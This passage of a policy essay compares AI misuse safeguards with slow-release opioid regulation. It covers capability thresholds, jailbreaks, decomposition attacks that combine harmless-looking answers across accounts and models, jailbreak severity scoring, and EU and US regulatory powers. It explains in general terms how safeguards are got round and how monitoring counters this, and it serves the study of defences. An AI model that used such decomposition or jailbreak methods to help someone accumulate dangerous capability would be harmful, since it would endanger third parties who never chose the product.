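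A fixed limit would also let capability keep growing. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

All of these figures measure general ability, which is a poor guide to how much a model could help someone with a weapon. For that, most developers use thresholds described in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' safety policies. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, for example, was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons and use them. This kind of threshold is the AI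 counterpart of a toxic blood level, but two careful testers could disagree about whether a model has reached it.

The fraction of capability released can also be a misleading measure of danger when harm depends on a threshold. Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps and a novice needs help with four of them. A jailbreak that covers three of those four provides 75 percent of the missing help, but the novice still can't carry out the attack without the other 25 percent. Developers usually don't know where such thresholds lie. If they did, a cap just below one would be extremely valuable. The argument for capping is as strong in principle as it is for drugs, but without that knowledge a developer will find it much harder to show that a particular cap is low enough.

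### The harm falls mostly on other people

A patient who drinks alcohol while taking a slow-release opioid risks their own life, so they have a reason to heed the label. Even so, the FDA did not think a warning was enough for Palladone. A person who wants to misuse an AI model wants the safeguard to fail, so a warning will not deter them.

The victims of misuse did not choose the product and may get nothing from it. Customers have little reason to pay more, or accept more refused requests, to protect strangers. A developer that caps its model's dangerous abilities therefore bears the cost, while other people get most of the benefit. This strengthens the case for requiring caps by law.

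AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may look just like an ordinary work email. A model can't refuse to write such emails without also refusing ordinary ones, but an email scanner can check the link. The essay acknowledges that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society. It argues that developers have a moral duty to bear some of that burden, but finds no legal tool to make them.

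A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that developers should intervene in the model in some cases and elsewhere in others. That seems right, and it suggests that capping a model's capabilities matters most where other defences are missing. A cap on writing persuasive emails would block many legitimate uses and prevent little harm, because email scanners already exist, whereas nobody has a comparable filter for a new pathogen.

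### Slow release and slow accumulation

Slow release doesn't reduce a patient's total exposure to a drug. It protects the patient only because the body clears the drug as it arrives. With steady release, the amount in the body levels off at

amount = release rate / *k*

where *k* is the elimination rate constant. In the earlier example of a 24-milligram tablet, that was about 4.3 milligrams. If the body cleared nothing, *k* would be zero and the amount would never level off. After 24 hours the patient would have all 24 milligrams on board, exactly as if the tablet had dumped its dose that morning.

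Answers from an AI model are more like a drug that the body never clears, because a person can save them and use them months later. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies misuse in which someone combines answers that each look harmless, and finds that defences that monitor all of a user's requests together, rather than one at a time, are promising. AI Snake Oil gives a reason to expect this to work better, which is that an account may have made hundreds of requests, and these give an investigator much more evidence than any single one.

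*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that such monitoring cannot both protect well against persistent attackers and rarely block honest users, unless the developer has some additional resource, such as a reliable way to link requests. The attacker may also get the answers from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that individually safe models can be dangerous together, so testing them one at a time is inadequate.

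The medical comparison is most likely to mislead a developer about clearance. The body clears a drug between doses, but a user can keep every answer a model gives, so a daily quota only slows how fast the answers accumulate. To limit the final amount, the developer has to cap the total, either by limiting what an account can ever reach or by leaving the ability out of the model. Accumulated answers are less useful than a sudden release in one respect, because the person has to fit them together and recognise the wrong ones.

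### The nearest thing to clearance

Some dangerous knowledge does lose its value with time. An exploit stops working on a machine once the owner installs the fix. Defenders can therefore remove exploits roughly as the liver removes a drug, and the same formula applies. As an invented example, suppose attackers acquire ten new exploits a month. If defenders make half of the existing exploits useless every month, the number of working exploits levels off at about 14. If they take a year to disable half, it levels off at about 173. Slowing attackers down is worthwhile where defenders fix flaws quickly, as in web browsers, but much less so for power stations or biology.

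Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks includes something like drug clearance, in that a jailbreak's score can fall over time. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have scored high in December 2021 but would score zero today, because the scale's baseline is what attackers can already do with other tools, and that has grown.

A baseline can move for two reasons. One is that defenders have reduced the danger, as with Log4Shell, which they can now easily find and repair. This resembles the body clearing a drug, though it doesn't help an organisation that never installed the repair. The other is that a freely available model has gained the same dangerous ability. The jailbreak then also scores zero, but nobody is safer. Similarly, a patient's extra dose would look small if their blood already contained a lot of the drug.

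OpenAI's safety policy, which METR quotes, avoids this problem in biology and chemistry by comparing a model's help for novices with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Under this approach, an ability still counts after other models have acquired it, but it would also still count after better defences had made it harmless. A regulator would learn more from using both baselines than from either alone, because the moving one shows how much danger one more failure would add today and the fixed one shows how far the danger has risen in total.

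### What regulators can demand

Drug regulators can ask every manufacturer of a controlled-release opioid to run the same kind of worst-case test, with alcohol at set strengths, and can keep a product off the market until the company reformulates it. AI regulators have some of these powers in Europe and few in the United States.

The EU comes closest, because *Article 93* of its AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can make promises a company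 offers in these discussions legally binding.

The EU leaves the details of testing largely to developers. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act, expects companies to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. According to METR, they must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But each company defines its own levels, as if every drug company chose how much alcohol to use in its own test.

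California's Senate Bill 53 takes a similar approach. According to METR's extract, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow the framework. A developer that ignores its framework breaks the law, but developers write the frameworks themselves.

US federal policy has been mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026, offered a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences or advance approval. Ten days later, the government used export controls to stop Fable 5. *Fable's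 Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The government could evidently remove a model from the market, but it had no established test for when to do so.

In September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the text left open the possibility of making its steps law. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies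 agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act is the closest to drug regulation:

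| Power | Drug regulators | EU | US government, December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the test | Yes | Broad principles; developers choose the details | No; testing is voluntary | Yes; government evaluators would work inside companies |
| Stop a product before sale | Yes | No general approval system | No licensing system | Yes |
| Demand a safer version | Yes | Yes, after an evaluation raises serious concern | No general power | Yes, through binding standards |
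| Remove a product from sale | Yes | Yes | Only through other laws, such as export controls | Yes, through emergency orders |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice as long as open models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this liability would cover an attack that a model carries out by itself, but would not clearly cover harm by a criminal who jailbreaks a model and uses its answers.

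Even a government with all these powers couldn't simply copy the alcohol test. Spirits of about 40 percent alcohol are about as strong as most people drink, so a laboratory can test the worst case. Jailbreaks have no known maximum strength, and a developer could train its safeguards to pass any fixed set of attacks. The better equivalent is to test the model with every safeguard switched off. Outsiders should run this test because, as AI Snake Oil points out, a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it can't prevent.

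### What survives

The distinction between how often a barrier fails and how much one failure releases applies equally to AI and medicines. So does the lesson from Palladone's pellets that dividing something dangerous into many parts gives little protection if one cause can open them all. The case for making a product safer rather than adding a warning is even stronger for AI, because the people who misuse AI want its safeguards to fail.

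Slow release of a dangerous AI capability is safe only where defenders repair the damage faster than attackers collect what they need. There is little sign of that in biology, so developers should not assume that slow release is safe in itself. The calculations of doses and peaks used for medicines don't apply to AI either, because nobody can yet measure a dangerous capability well enough to put a number into the formula.
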